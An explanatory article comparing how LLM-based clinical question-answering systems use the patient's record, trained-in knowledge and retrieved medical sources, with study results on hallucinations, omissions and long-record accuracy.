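# Answering clinical questions from the patient's record alone or with retrieved medical sources: how each works and how each fails

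## What does a clinical answer draw on, and what does retrieval add?

Clinical question answering is the use of software to answer questions that come up in patient care, such as what last year's scan showed, whether two drugs interact, or whether a dose suits the patient. Most new systems run on a large language model, a program that learns from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next and can then write answers in prose. Hospitals have begun to use these systems at scale. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports 80,465 tasks from 2,635 users during eleven months of Scout, a tool that Duke University's health system built into its electronic record.

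A model's clinical answer can draw on three things. The patient's record, or chart, is everything a health system holds on one person: notes, test results, medication lists, letters. Trained-in knowledge is what the model learned in training and can use without any document in its input. Outside sources are documents about medicine in general, such as guidelines, drug labels, textbooks and research papers. In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, a system searches a collection of documents and places the passages it finds in the model's input before the model answers.

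The chart and the outside documents both reach the model as text in its context window, the amount of text it can read at once, measured in tokens (pieces of words). A clinician can open the same text and compare it with the answer. Knowledge the model learned in training comes with no source text to check, and it stops at the date when training ended. Designers differ in whether they let the model use the chart, outside documents or trained-in knowledge. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR, a Stanford system that loads a patient's chart into the context window for whatever period the clinician picks. Some hospital systems are explicitly instructed to use only the record.

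The reliability of a model's trained-in knowledge depends on what its training text contained, and general prose contains little about drug safety. Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *LABEL*, checked 574 drugs and found that Wikipedia names 20.3% of the conditions a drug treats but only 9.8% of its contraindications, the conditions in which a patient must not take it. They then tested Qwen2.5, a family of openly available models, on five-option questions with no documents supplied. Accuracy on what a drug treats rose from 31.5% with the smallest model to 49.8% with one 28 times larger, but accuracy on contraindications stayed between 22% and 27% at every size, when guessing would score 20%. These models are small by the standards of late 2026, and the leading ones surely contain more of this information. Even so, a model's fluent account of what a drug treats is poor evidence that it can recall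 who should avoid the drug.

### How retrieval works

*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) divides the standard pipeline into three stages: building a searchable collection, searching it, and generating the answer.

Developers build the collection of sources once, before anyone asks a question. They choose the documents, and software cuts them into passages. *Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models* used 14 textbooks and 109 guidelines and consensus statements, cut into passages of at most 500 tokens with a 20% overlap between neighbours. The overlap makes it less likely that a cut will separate text that belongs together. For example, the FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for apixaban, the US regulator's label for a common anticoagulant (a drug that prevents blood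 clots), gives a reduced dose in one sentence and lists the conditions for using it in three bullet points below. A cut between them would put the dose in one passage and its conditions in another.

A separate neural network, the encoder, then turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers. Training has arranged these vectors so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. When a question comes in, the same encoder turns it into a vector too, and the system scores every passage *d* against the question *Q* by the cosine of the angle between them:

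similarity(Q, d) = E(Q) · E(d) / (‖E(Q)‖ × ‖E(d)‖)

Here E(Q) and E(d) are the two vectors. The top of the fraction multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products. Dividing by the bottom removes the effect of their lengths, so the score depends only on their directions. A score near 1 means the two texts are close in meaning, to the extent that the encoder captures meaning. The system keeps the *k* highest-scoring passages. Kim and colleagues set *k* at 16.

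Matching on meaning has an older rival, matching on words. *Overview of RAG-based and LLM-based approaches to personalization in healthcare AI applications* gives the usual trade-off: keyword search is dependable for exact terms and fails when the relevant passage is worded differently. The usual formula for it, BM25, adds up a score for each question word *q* that occurs in the passage:

BM25(Q, d) = Σ IDF(q) × f (k₁ + 1) / [ f + k₁ (1 − b + b × length of d / average length) ]

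IDF(q) is large for words that are rare in the collection, *f* is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, and k₁ and b control how quickly repetition stops raising the score and how heavily long passages are penalized. The apixaban label shows why one might want both methods. Its adult dosing section uses the brand name Eliquis throughout, so a keyword search for "apixaban" doesn't match the drug's name there, while a good encoder will have learned to associate the two names. But the section also contains several nearly identical sentences about 2.5 mg twice daily, for different conditions, and their vectors will lie close together. Matching the exact words "atrial fibrillation" helps to tell them apart.

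*Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering* (AlMannaa, Tseriotou and colleagues, 2025) runs both searches and merges the two rankings by reciprocal rank fusion. Each search gives a passage a score of 1 / (*c* + rank), where *c* is a constant, and the system adds the two scores. With *c* at 60, a passage that comes second in both lists scores 1/62 + 1/62, or 0.032. One that comes first in one list and thirtieth in the other scores 1/61 + 1/90, or 0.028. A passage that both searches rank highly can therefore outscore one that only a single search ranks first. Another model then reranks the remaining passages. For each token in the question, it finds the best-matching token in the passage, and it adds up the scores of those matches.

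The software then pastes the chosen passages and the question into one input, and the model writes an answer. *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support* used 20 passages of up to about 2,048 tokens each, or up to about 41,000 tokens of retrieved text for one question.

Retrieval doesn't change the model or remove what it learned in training. It adds passages of text, which the model can follow, overlook or blend with what it already learned. The search can also return the wrong passages. In Kim and colleagues' test, medical experts judged only 22% of them relevant. A passage that contains the missing fact can help a good deal, though the model can still answer incorrectly. Rayeed and colleagues gave three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters either a passage of general prose or a passage from the drug's FDA label. On the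 135 contraindication questions where the label named the condition, accuracy was 40.0% with the general prose and 55.8% with the label passage. On the 211 questions where it did not, the label passage lowered accuracy by 4.9 points.

### Two different methods called RAG

Researchers use "RAG" to mean retrieving either medical reference material or parts of patients' records. Both uses rely on the same techniques but have very different effects. In *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026) reviewed 157 health care studies under a definition that covers guidelines, research literature, hospital protocols and patients' records. The documents searched were public, sometimes mixed with others, in 119 studies (75.8%) and came from health records in 21 (13.4%).

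*Clinical entity augmented retrieval for clinical information extraction* points out that one patient's notes can exceed the context window, and that cutting them off risks losing valuable information. Searching within the record addresses this by splitting the chart into passages and retrieving the ones relevant to the question. AlMannaa and colleagues do this with hospital notes in 512-token pieces, which they put back into date order before the model reads them. *EHR-RAG* (2026) applies the method to structured hospital data to predict outcomes such as readmission, and *Evaluating RAG Configurations for Clinical Information Extraction from EHR Notes* applies it to nursing notes in aged care. All three approaches are called RAG, but none adds medical facts that the chart did not already contain.

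A system can therefore use RAG and still be record-only. Scout, for example, searches in several steps across a patient's notes, laboratory results, medications and imaging reports, and it does not diagnose or recommend treatment. The plain name for this use is search within the record. RAG without qualification usually means retrieval from outside sources. The claim that "RAG improves accuracy" is unclear unless the reader knows which collection the system searched, because a better search of the chart cannot find a dosing rule that isn't written there.

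### Three kinds of question

Whether this helps depends on the clinician's question. Some questions are about the patient's record, such as when she started apixaban or what her last creatinine was. Others are about medicine in general, such as which patients should take a lower dose of apixaban. The rest are about what to do for this patient, such as whether her dose is right.

*Taxonomy of Comprehensive Safety for Clinical Agents* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) sorts requests for information by whether the answer needs facts about the patient, medical reference material, help with the app itself, or some combination, so that a chatbot can pick the right source before it answers. In the paper's example, a drug database can answer "What is metformin?", but "Can I take metformin during pregnancy?" also needs the history of the patient asking about this diabetes drug. A search on the drug's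 name would treat the two questions much alike. In the paper's data, the hardest distinction was between questions that need a reference and questions a model can safely answer from training. The classifiers often mistook a question about prognosis after liver cancer surgery for general knowledge, and the human annotators had also been slow to settle many of the cases that the classifiers got wrong.

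The mix of questions varies with the tool. *MedArena* (2026) collected clinicians' own questions on a platform where they compare the answers of different models. About a third concerned medical knowledge and evidence, and roughly another third concerned treatment and guidelines. The treatment and guideline questions tended to include details of a particular patient, which the clinician had typed in. Scout's users have the chart attached and mostly want information from it. Of their tasks, 40.4% involved summary or synthesis, 15.9% retrieval of something specific, and 10.9% extraction into a structured form. A further 14.7% involved evaluating or deriving something, which may require a rule from outside the record.

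Clinicians can supply that rule themselves. A clinician can turn "Is her dose right?", a question about treatment, into a question about the record by asking "Does she meet at least two of these three criteria?" and writing out the criteria. Record-only systems are useful for answering such questions, provided the clinician knows the rule and types it correctly.

### One dose, four systems

An invented case shows how a clinical answer combines the sources. An 82-year-old woman has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can lead to stroke. She weighs 58 kg. Her serum creatinine, a blood level that rises when the kidneys filter poorly, is 1.2 mg/dL. She takes apixaban 5 mg twice daily, and her doctor asks whether the dose is right.

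Section 2.1 of the current US label (revised April 2025) sets the dose at 5 mg twice daily for most patients with nonvalvular atrial fibrillation. It lowers the dose to 2.5 mg twice daily for patients with at least two of three characteristics: age 80 or over, weight 60 kg or less, and creatinine 1.5 mg/dL or more. She has the first two but not the third, so the label's dose for her is 2.5 mg twice daily. She is taking double that.

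The calculation assumes that her atrial fibrillation is nonvalvular and that she takes none of the interacting drugs, such as ritonavir, for which the label gives a separate adjustment. The dose also depends on the reason for treatment. If she were taking apixaban for a clot in a leg vein, the label's dose after the first week would be 5 mg twice daily, and the three criteria would not apply.

Her chart contains all the facts about her, but it doesn't contain the rule from the label unless a pharmacist wrote it in a note. The table shows the answer each design should give if it works as intended.

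| System | What the model has to work with | A sound answer |
|---|---|---|
| Strict record-only | Her chart | She is 82, weighs 58 kg, has a creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL and takes 5 mg twice daily for atrial fibrillation. The chart contains no dosing rule, so it cannot settle whether the dose is right. |
| Trained-in knowledge | Her details and whatever the model recalls | She meets two of the three criteria for a lower dose, so it should be 2.5 mg twice daily. No source to open. |
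| Literature-only | Passages from the label | The dose is 5 mg twice daily for most patients and 2.5 mg for those with two of the three characteristics. Her age, weight and creatinine are needed to decide. |
| Combined | Her chart and passages from the label | Her age and weight meet two of the three criteria, so the label's dose is 2.5 mg twice daily. Each fact links to the chart and the rule links to section 2.1. |

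The record-only answer is correct and gives a doctor who knows the apixaban rule nearly everything needed, but a doctor who doesn't know the rule might well be reassured by a tidy list of normal-looking values next to a standard dose. The model probably saw the rule in training, and it may add that she qualifies for a lower dose. That is true, but it is an unsupported claim, meaning that the supplied text does not back it. A strict system should leave out even true unsupported claims, because allowing them would also let in false ones. Duke's team set a stricter rule for doses. In April 2026 clinicians there found that the model sometimes misread written dose descriptions and added them up wrongly, in output that looked plausible, so the team told Scout to copy medication details word for word and do no dose calculations.

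A large current model relying on trained-in knowledge would very likely get this patient right, since the apixaban rule is well known and widely published. But its answer would look no different if it had misremembered the rule as requiring all three criteria. The label's list of sections changed in April 2025 includes those on children's doses and interacting drugs, but not section 2.1. A model trained before those changes could therefore give outdated advice about a child even if it was right about this woman.

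A literature-only system risks answering without the patient details it needs. Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Can I Take Another Dose?*, tested a similar problem with 230 consumer questions about acetaminophen and ibuprofen. Of these, 42 could not be answered from what the person had written, mostly because a detail such as the time of the last dose was missing. They ran eight models with and without a sheet of dosing rules from the product labels. The sheet raised accuracy in all eight, by a median of 3.7 points, but made six of them worse at recognising the unanswerable questions. GPT-5.4-mini recognised 69.0% of these without the sheet and 33.3% with it. The study used over-the-counter drugs and a fixed sheet with no search, so the size of the effect may not carry over to prescribing. Still, a model given the apixaban rule but not the patient's weight is in much the same position.

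The combined system is the only one of the four that can answer the doctor's question and show the source of every part of the answer. The search must return the paragraph on atrial fibrillation, not the neighbouring one on leg clots, and the system must take the patient's correct weight from the chart. The model must then apply the rule to the facts, a step that neither document contains. Most questions in Kousar and colleagues' test included the necessary facts, but even with the rules supplied too, the best model reached only 67.0% accuracy, compared with 49.6% for answering "no" every time. In one example, GPT-4o-mini approved 2,000 mg of acetaminophen twice a day after checking the total against the 4,000 mg daily maximum, although each dose was twice the 1,000 mg single-dose limit.

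## How does a record-only system work, and how often does it misstate the record?

A record-only system has to give a model the right parts of a patient's chart and keep the model from adding anything else. Stanford's ChatEHR is a useful example because Shah and colleagues published its full instructions and their method for counting its errors. Shah Lab, the Stanford group behind the tool, reports more than 3,400 active users and 150,000 sessions as of July 2026 on its web page *ChatEHR*.

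### Loading the chart

Stanford staff had a secure chat application from January 2024, but they had to copy text from the chart and paste it in. ChatEHR runs in a tab inside the electronic record and retrieves the text itself. When clinicians open the tab, they can choose data types and a time range from a menu. The types include notes, medication orders, laboratory results, diagnostic reports and the patient's records from other health systems. About a third of sessions include every type, and more than half include the outside records.

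The software then collects the data, mostly in FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health records, and counts the tokens to choose a model. If the chart is too long for the model's context window, the software splits it into parts, sends them to the model in parallel and combines the responses into one answer. Charts can reach 20 million tokens, and only about 35% of queries were under 120,000. Most answers still arrive within 20 seconds.

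Splitting a chart can separate an old entry from a later one that corrects it. For example, one part might contain a penicillin reaction from 2015 and another an allergy test from 2024 that ruled the allergy out. A model reading only the older part will report an allergy, and the final answer will be wrong unless the step that combines the responses reconciles the two. This problem doesn't arise when the whole chart fits in one context window, though models also tend to become less accurate as their input grows.

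The clinician's menu choice can also leave relevant records out of the model's input. If the clinician selects only the past year, a question about a childhood operation will look unanswerable even if the operation is in the chart.

### The instruction to use nothing else

ChatEHR gives the model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the clinician's question. The model is instructed to answer "based solely on the notes provided for a single patient", without making up facts or using outside knowledge, and to keep the medical terms and abbreviations used in the notes.

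Under a separate rule in the prompt, when the notes can't answer a question, the model must not fill the gap with assumptions or general medical knowledge. It should explain that the information is missing from the data or may fall outside the period the clinician selected, and it may add related findings from the same chart. The strict record-only answer about the apixaban dose follows this pattern.

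None of this removes what the model learned in training. The model may not always follow the instruction to use only the record, and it can't follow it literally, because the same prompt includes an instruction to interpret the data as well as report them. Reading "AF" as atrial fibrillation takes medical knowledge that the chart doesn't contain, and so does recognising that a creatinine of 4 mg/dL is a problem. In practice, the model has to read the record with ordinary medical competence without adding new medical claims, and the prompt doesn't define exactly where one ends and the other begins.

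Stanford's team chose this prompt from three candidates. They took 10 patient records and wrote five questions covering diagnostic reasoning, interpretation of findings and treatment planning. They ran all 50 combinations of patient and question through each prompt, which produced 150 responses. A physician gave each response 1 point if it was accurate and complete, half a point if incomplete or of limited clinical use, and nothing if wrong or unhelpful. The team chose the prompt with the highest total, but Shah and colleagues don't report the margin.

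I would be wary of reading this as a test of whether the prompt keeps outside knowledge out.

The scoring scale measured clinical usefulness and didn't separately score whether an answer stayed within the record. For a treatment question, the correct record-only answer is often that the notes don't have enough information to answer it. A rater could fairly give that answer half a point and give a full point to one that used general knowledge that wasn't labeled as such.

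The main argument for a record-only system is that its answers are easy to check. Every statement should come from one chart, which the clinician already has open, so nobody has to work out which of two guidelines is current or whether a study applies to this patient. A correct "the notes don't contain this" is also useful, because the clinician then knows to ask the patient or order the test.

Sometimes the answer is already in the chart. One pilot user had a lymph node biopsy in which almost 70 stains had failed to identify the type of cancer. ChatEHR found a diagnosis of sarcomatoid squamous cell carcinoma from another institution. Skin pathology specialists then reviewed the case, which ended in a definite diagnosis.

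Some answers are easier to check against the record than others. A clinician can refute a wrong laboratory value by finding one result, but may have to search the whole chart to refute a false claim that it contains no record of a stroke. The tool was supposed to save that work. When Shah and colleagues wrote their paper, ChatEHR did not yet link each fact to its place in the chart, though they planned to add these links. They also warn that people may check less as they get used to the tool.

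### Counting unsupported claims

Software can check answers against the chart in bulk because the chart is a bounded text. Shah and colleagues did this for a 10% sample of conversations from 9 September to 1 December 2025, which contained 719 summaries. The summaries averaged 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies each. They define a hallucination as a statement that the retrieved chart text does not contain or support, such as a procedure nobody documented, and an inaccuracy as one that contradicts that text, such as a laboratory value of 5.0 where the chart has 3.5. The July 2025 pilot had similar averages of 0.74 hallucinations and 1.75 inaccuracies across 447 summaries.

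Half of the 719 summaries contained no more than one unsupported claim. Since the average was 2.33, the other half must have averaged between 3.7 and 4.7. A clinician who has seen several clean summaries could therefore be unprepared for one with many unsupported claims.

In the pilot, a manual review found that most errors came from the model putting events in the wrong order, confusing numbers, attributing an action to the wrong person, or misjudging the overall plan, for instance by taking tests for a lung problem as tests for a heart problem. These are mostly misreadings of text in the model's input, so supplying a guideline would do little to prevent them.

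The checking method comes from Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*. Their system works in three steps:

1. A language model breaks the text into statements that each make a single claim, and does the same to the patient's notes. (The system can also work with whole sentences.)
2. For each statement, a search finds the most relevant facts from the notes, up to 50 in the best version.
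3. A verifier, here the same language model with a different prompt, compares the statement with those facts. It marks the statement as supported, not supported or not addressed.

One of their examples is a model-written summary about a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct. It yielded 30 statements, of which 27 passed. One failed statement was that doctors had intubated him "due to worsening septic shock". He did have septic shock, but according to the nursing notes he was intubated for a procedure.

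To test the verifier, Chung and colleagues had 25 clinicians label 13,290 statements about 100 hospital patients, three to each statement. On sentences from model-written summaries, the verifier agreed with the clinicians' final label 92.7% of the time. The clinicians agreed with one another on 84.7% of such sentences.

Most of that agreement was on plainly supported statements. Where at least one clinician had chosen "not supported", agreement was only 31% to 34%. Selecting statements with a negative vote is bound to lower the figure somewhat, but agreement was also close to chance. An error count like ChatEHR's consists of these "not supported" verdicts, so it is less certain than the 92.7% suggests.

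Stanford's version for ChatEHR, which differs from the original, cuts both the summary and the chart into 500-character passages. For each summary passage, it retrieves up to 200 similar chart passages. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, then checks whether every clinically relevant fact in the summary passage follows from the retrieved passages. A second prompt classifies the facts that fail this check as hallucinations or inaccuracies.

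This check will count some correct statements as hallucinations because the search can miss the sentences that support them. Two hundred passages contain at most 100,000 characters, or roughly 25,000 tokens, while most ChatEHR queries involved more than 120,000 tokens.

The verifier's instructions also treat a fact as unsupported if it is "only inferable by external knowledge". Chung and colleagues' original prompt was more lenient. In one of its examples, a heart scan shows that the left ventricle pumps out 23% of its blood with each beat, and the statement "Mr. Sanchez has severe cardiac disease" counts as supported. A cardiologist would agree, but inferring the diagnosis from the number takes medical knowledge, so Stanford's verifier could reject the statement. It would then have to be classified as a hallucination or an inaccuracy, because the second prompt has no category for a sound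 inference.

The strict rule matches ChatEHR's own prompt, which forbids outside knowledge. Under this rule, the count is a better measure of how often the model went beyond the chart than of how often it misled anyone. Shah and colleagues don't report how many of the 2.33 claims were true inferences. Their second prompt also asks for a harm rating from 1 to 5, but the published results are counts, so naming the wrong author of a note weighs as much as getting a potassium level wrong.

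The check also undercounts errors because it can't detect omissions and it treats the chart as true, so an error copied from an old note passes. It covered only summaries. Classified by wording, 42.3% of ChatEHR queries were questions and 30.6% were requests for summaries, so the most common kind of use has no measured error rate. User ratings provide limited evidence. For requests about a patient's history, 77.3% of ratings were positive for questions and 67.3% for summaries. But only about 5% of users leave ratings, and users won't report errors they haven't noticed.

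### Trained-in knowledge in answers from the record

The best evidence on answering questions comes from ArchEHR-QA, a test built at the US National Library of Medicine. To make its 134 cases, Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025, *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs*) took questions about hospital stays from a public health forum and matched each one to a discharge summary from a database of real, de-identified patients. The question and the record therefore come from different people, and the researchers changed small details in the question, such as "mother" to "father", to make them fit. Clinicians labelled the sentences in the note that an answer needs and wrote a reference answer of about 75 words. A system receives the question and an excerpt from the note, and must write an answer of the same length that cites sentences in the excerpt.

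The task became a public competition with 29 teams and 75 submitted systems (Soni, Gayen and Demner-Fushman, 2025, *Overview of the ArchEHR-QA 2025 Shared Task on Grounded Question Answering*). Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025), in *Automated Evaluation Can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses*, then tested 24 systems from the competition and four of their own on 100 cases. Three medical students rated each of the 2,800 answers on three points: whether it addressed the question, how it used the note, and whether it used general medical knowledge. This gave 8,400 judgments on each point.

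The table shows the results counted in three ways. The last column comes from a statistical model that estimates how reliable each rater is and infers the most likely correct label.

| Rating of the answer | All judgments | At least two of three raters | Statistical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the question in full | 45.5% | 45.9% | 45.6% |
| Contradicts the note | 7.3% | 3.6% | 14.0% |
| Adds sound general knowledge | 27.3% | 20.8% | 33.9% |
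| Adds wrong or conflicting knowledge | 3.8% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The method of counting has little effect on the share of full answers, but it changes the estimate for contradictions almost fourfold. The three raters often disagreed. On general knowledge, they all chose the same label for only 45.0% of answers.

The training material may have added to the confusion. In its model example, someone asks about a friend's recovery from viral meningitis. The guidelines mark an answer as contradicting the note on the grounds that the note ruled out a viral cause, but the note describes the meningitis as "likely caused by a virus". They also mark the answer as using no general knowledge, although its statement that viral meningitis can have a fluctuating course is not in the note.

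Even with that uncertainty, systems clearly use trained-in knowledge in answers that are supposed to rest on the record. In 31.1% of judgments, the answer was rated as containing some general knowledge, and in about one in eight of those, that knowledge was rated wrong or conflicting. In one case, the family of an 88-year-old woman who had hit her head asked why she had received antibiotics. According to the note, an X-ray showed that she was developing pneumonia. One system answered that the antibiotics were a precaution against infection after the head injury, which is plausible in general but false for this patient.

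The answer that raters liked best in this case also went beyond the note. It correctly gave pneumonia as the reason and added that untreated pneumonia could have led to further complications. Stanford's verifier could well have rejected that addition, but the rating scheme here awarded a point for sound general knowledge. Clinicians also add general knowledge when they write answers. In another case, a family asked why surgeons had operated on a man's aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the body's main artery. The clinician's reference answer explained that a ruptured aorta must be repaired immediately or the patient will die. The note records the rupture and the emergency operation, but not the explanation the family was asking for.

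The main difficulty with a strict ban on general knowledge is that most of what entered these answers was sound, and some of it improved them. The lowest ratings for answering the question went mainly to systems that rephrased the note without addressing the patient's question. But a patient can't tell the sound additions from the false ones, and the false explanation about the head injury read as smoothly as the true one about pneumonia.

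In 2026 the organisers made the rule stricter and required answers to use "only information from the notes" (*Neural at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, 2026). Teams tried to enforce this in different ways. Hosen, Hussein and colleagues (2026), in *HealthNLP_Retrievers at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, relied on a prompt that gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the role of a clinical documentation specialist and barred external medical knowledge. Their system came fifth in answer generation. They take its MEDCON score of 38.7 as proof that it added no unsupported medical concepts. But the score can't show this, because MEDCON compares the medical concepts in an answer with those in the clinician's reference answer, not with the note.

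Irankhah and Fodeh (2026), in *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, built the restriction into one version of their system. Models first drafted an answer that cited sentences from the note, and a second step rewrote the draft using only those sentences. This version scored 33.99 on the 20 development cases, against 34.01 for their best setup. The scores also reflect similarity to a reference answer, so they suggest that the restriction barely lowered quality but don't show how many unsupported claims it removed. Some remained when the models combined several sentences from the note into a paraphrase that no single sentence fully supported, much as the summary in Chung and colleagues' example had added a reason for the intubation.

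### What summaries leave out

A summary can mislead even when every sentence in it is accurate. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* describes a pilot of MedAgentBrief, a tool that drafts a summary of a patient's hospital stay from the notes. Every morning for ten weeks from August 2025, 11 physicians on a 24-bed unit received a draft for each patient, which they could use, edit or ignore.

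The physicians gave feedback on 100 drafts and judged that 25% had omissions, 20% had inaccuracies and 2% had hallucinations. They rated 88 as having no potential for harm even if nobody edited them, and one as likely to cause moderate harm. These figures probably make the tool look slightly better than it is, because the physicians had chosen to use 88 of the 100 drafts.

The draft rated as likely to cause moderate harm correctly recorded that the patient had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics. It left out that the patient had already completed a nine-day course of treatment and was taking the oral antibiotics to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. A doctor reading the draft would naturally assume the oral antibiotics were the rest of the treatment. Independent reviewers later judged that the draft posed no risk, but a check like VeriFact would not have flagged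 the omission, because the sentence about the switch was true.

The 2% can't be compared directly with ChatEHR's 0.73 hallucinations per summary, because the two figures measure different things. MedAgentBrief performs one fixed task on the notes from a single hospital stay, while ChatEHR's users ask for whatever they like from charts that may cover many years. The checking also differed, since a busy physician looks for mistakes that matter to the patient, while Stanford's verifier tests every clinically relevant fact and rejects sound inferences. In both studies, the models misstated what was in the record more often than they invented something new.

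Omissions need another kind of test, because someone has to decide what the summary should have contained. In the test that *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) proposes, clinicians list the key facts for each patient, and several language models vote on whether the summary includes them. This suits discharge summaries, because doctors broadly know in advance what the next doctor will need. It is harder to apply to a tool like ChatEHR, where the clinician can ask anything and nobody has listed the facts the answer should contain.

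## Can a model find what matters in a long record?

A fact can be in the patient's chart, and even in the model's context window, without affecting the answer. As a language model writes each word, it assigns weights to the tokens in its input, and these weights add up to a fixed total. A long chart can contain thousands of irrelevant lines, many of them near-copies because clinicians often carry old text forward into new notes. The line that should decide the answer shares the total weight with all of them, so it can receive too little.

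*Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) describes an effect called "lost in the middle", in which models retrieve information near the centre of a long input far less reliably than information near either end. In a chart sorted by date, the centre might contain an entry for a drug that a doctor stopped two years ago.

Some models remain accurate on moderately long records. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) covers records of 1,420 to 26,739 tokens. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell from 96.4% on the shortest quarter of records to 93.8% on the longest quarter, while the accuracy of a model a tenth of its size fell from 61.3% to 40.6%. The longer records also involved different patients and questions, so length may not fully explain these drops.

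### The same decision with three inputs

A model can answer a question about a long record incorrectly because it missed a fact, or because it found the fact but used it incorrectly. *ObGynLongBench* (Xiang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) separates these two causes by asking the same question with three different inputs.

The 1,500 questions come from the records of 976 pregnancies at one hospital. Each question is set at a point where a clinical decision was due and has four options, and the correct answer follows from a rule in a textbook or guideline. Language models did most of the work of extracting the rules, matching them to patients and writing the questions. Three obstetrics residents then checked 100 questions chosen at random. By majority, they judged 96 of the answers correct, one wrong and three uncertain.

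The questions leave out diagnoses and test values, so the model has to get them from its input. That input is one of the following:

- **Key evidence only:** the few items from the record that support the answer.
- **Same-day records:** everything from the day of the decision.
- **Full history:** everything up to the decision, which averages 30,800 tokens and includes 479 laboratory tests and 25 notes.

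Gemini-3-Flash, the most accurate of the 17 models, scored 79.1% with the key evidence, 67.1% with the same-day records and 68.7% with the full history. The drop in accuracy from key evidence to full history ranged from 7.6 points for Phi-4-mini to 22.7 for MedGemma-1.5-4B, with a median of 13.8. Phi-4-mini had less accuracy to lose because it scored only 58.7% with the key evidence.

Fourteen of the 17 models did better with the full history than with the same-day records, usually by less than five points. The other three did worse. Xiang and colleagues link this to context windows shorter than 256,000 tokens, but two other models with short windows did better with the full history, so window size can't be the whole explanation.

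Gemini-3-Flash got 20.9% of the questions wrong even when it was given the key evidence. Apart from a few caused by flawed questions, these errors were failures of medical knowledge or reasoning, and a guideline might prevent some of them. The model's accuracy fell another 10.4 percentage points when it had to find the same facts in the full history. A guideline doesn't contain the patient's test results, so it can't replace one that the model overlooked.

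This split is not entirely clean, because choosing the key evidence takes medical knowledge. Decisions about cholestasis of pregnancy, a liver condition, depend on itching, bile acid levels, liver enzymes and the week of pregnancy. When a model receives only those items, the selection itself indicates which facts matter, and the prompt describes them as another physician's choice. A model given the full history needs medical knowledge to pick out the bile acid levels, and a guideline would list them. Outside sources might therefore recover some of the 10.4 points. The experiment can't show how many, since none of its inputs combined the full history with a guideline.

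Average accuracy with the full history also fell as the evidence became more widely spread. Across the 17 models, it was 61.0% when the rule needed one finding, 58.9% when it needed several from about the same time, and 54.2% when it needed evidence from further back. Gemini-3-Flash was an exception and did best when the rule needed several findings from about the same time.

Claude Haiku 4.5's errors also tended to recur in the same patient. Among 240 patients with two decision points each, it got 61.4% of the second questions right after a correct first answer and 48.8% after a wrong one. For Gemini-3-Flash, the difference was under one percentage point. A clinician who catches a model like Haiku in one mistake has some reason to distrust its other answers about that patient.

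All 17 models are small or built for speed. The researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning in the open models because it often overran the context window. The records are in Chinese and come from one hospital, so the drop could well be larger or smaller elsewhere.

Multiple choice may also hide part of the problem, because the options hint at what to look for. AlMannaa and colleagues found evidence of this by asking the same questions with and without answer options. When Qwen2.5-32B wrote its own answers, it scored 76.0 out of 100 for correctness with only the relevant notes and 67.9 with all the patient's notes. When it chose from a list, the extra notes did not lower its accuracy, which was 90.3% with the relevant notes and 91.0% with all of them.

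### Stronger models and longer charts

Larger models also leave out facts that are in the record. In *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 508 questions about Stanford patients, who had a median of 400 notes each. Doctors might ask these questions when admitting someone to hospital. A model wrote the questions and reference answers, and physicians checked both. The main measure was recall, the share of facts in the reference answer that the model's answer also contained.

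Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with a recall of 0.78 when it read the most recent notes, up to about 925,000 tokens, so it left out roughly a fifth of the facts. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to describe a patient's history of pancreatitis. It correctly reported two episodes linked to alcohol but omitted two later admissions at which lipase, the enzyme that usually rises in pancreatitis, was normal. A doctor reading the answer could easily think that a new bout of pain was pancreatitis again.

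Invented facts were rare by comparison. In a sample of answers, 99.2% of the facts had support somewhere in the record. A fact counted as supported if any note backed it, so an out-of-date dose would count too.

The recall figures probably understate the systems' performance somewhat. Clinicians can reasonably disagree about how much an answer should include, and when Cahoon and colleagues scored each answer against the most favourable of several valid references, recall rose by 0.12 on average. They also counted every fact equally, so missing a date lowered recall as much as missing a diagnosis. But even when scored against the most favourable reference, the best systems omitted facts.

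### Reading the whole record or searching it

Instead of taking a long input, a model can be given passages found by searching the record. To compare the two approaches, Cahoon and colleagues retrieved the 50 passages closest in meaning to the question, about 50,000 tokens in all. Recall was generally as good as or better than when the model read the recent notes, with 69% fewer tokens on average. At June 2026 prices, one question to Claude Opus 4.7 cost about $5.00 with a full context window and $0.25 with 50 passages.

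Search can also find a fact that a model misses when it reads many notes at once. For a patient with a cough and breathlessness, search retrieved the latest lung function test, from 2019, which showed severe airflow obstruction. Claude Opus 4.7 had missed this test when reading the recent notes, although the test was in its input.

*Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026) reports an apparently much larger advantage for search. The researchers tested four small models on simulated medical conversations based on real hospital records, with histories averaging about 35,000 tokens. They compared five inputs: the full history, the most recent sessions, passages found by search, short facts that a model had extracted in advance, and a mix of passages and facts. All except the full history had a limit of 7,000 tokens.

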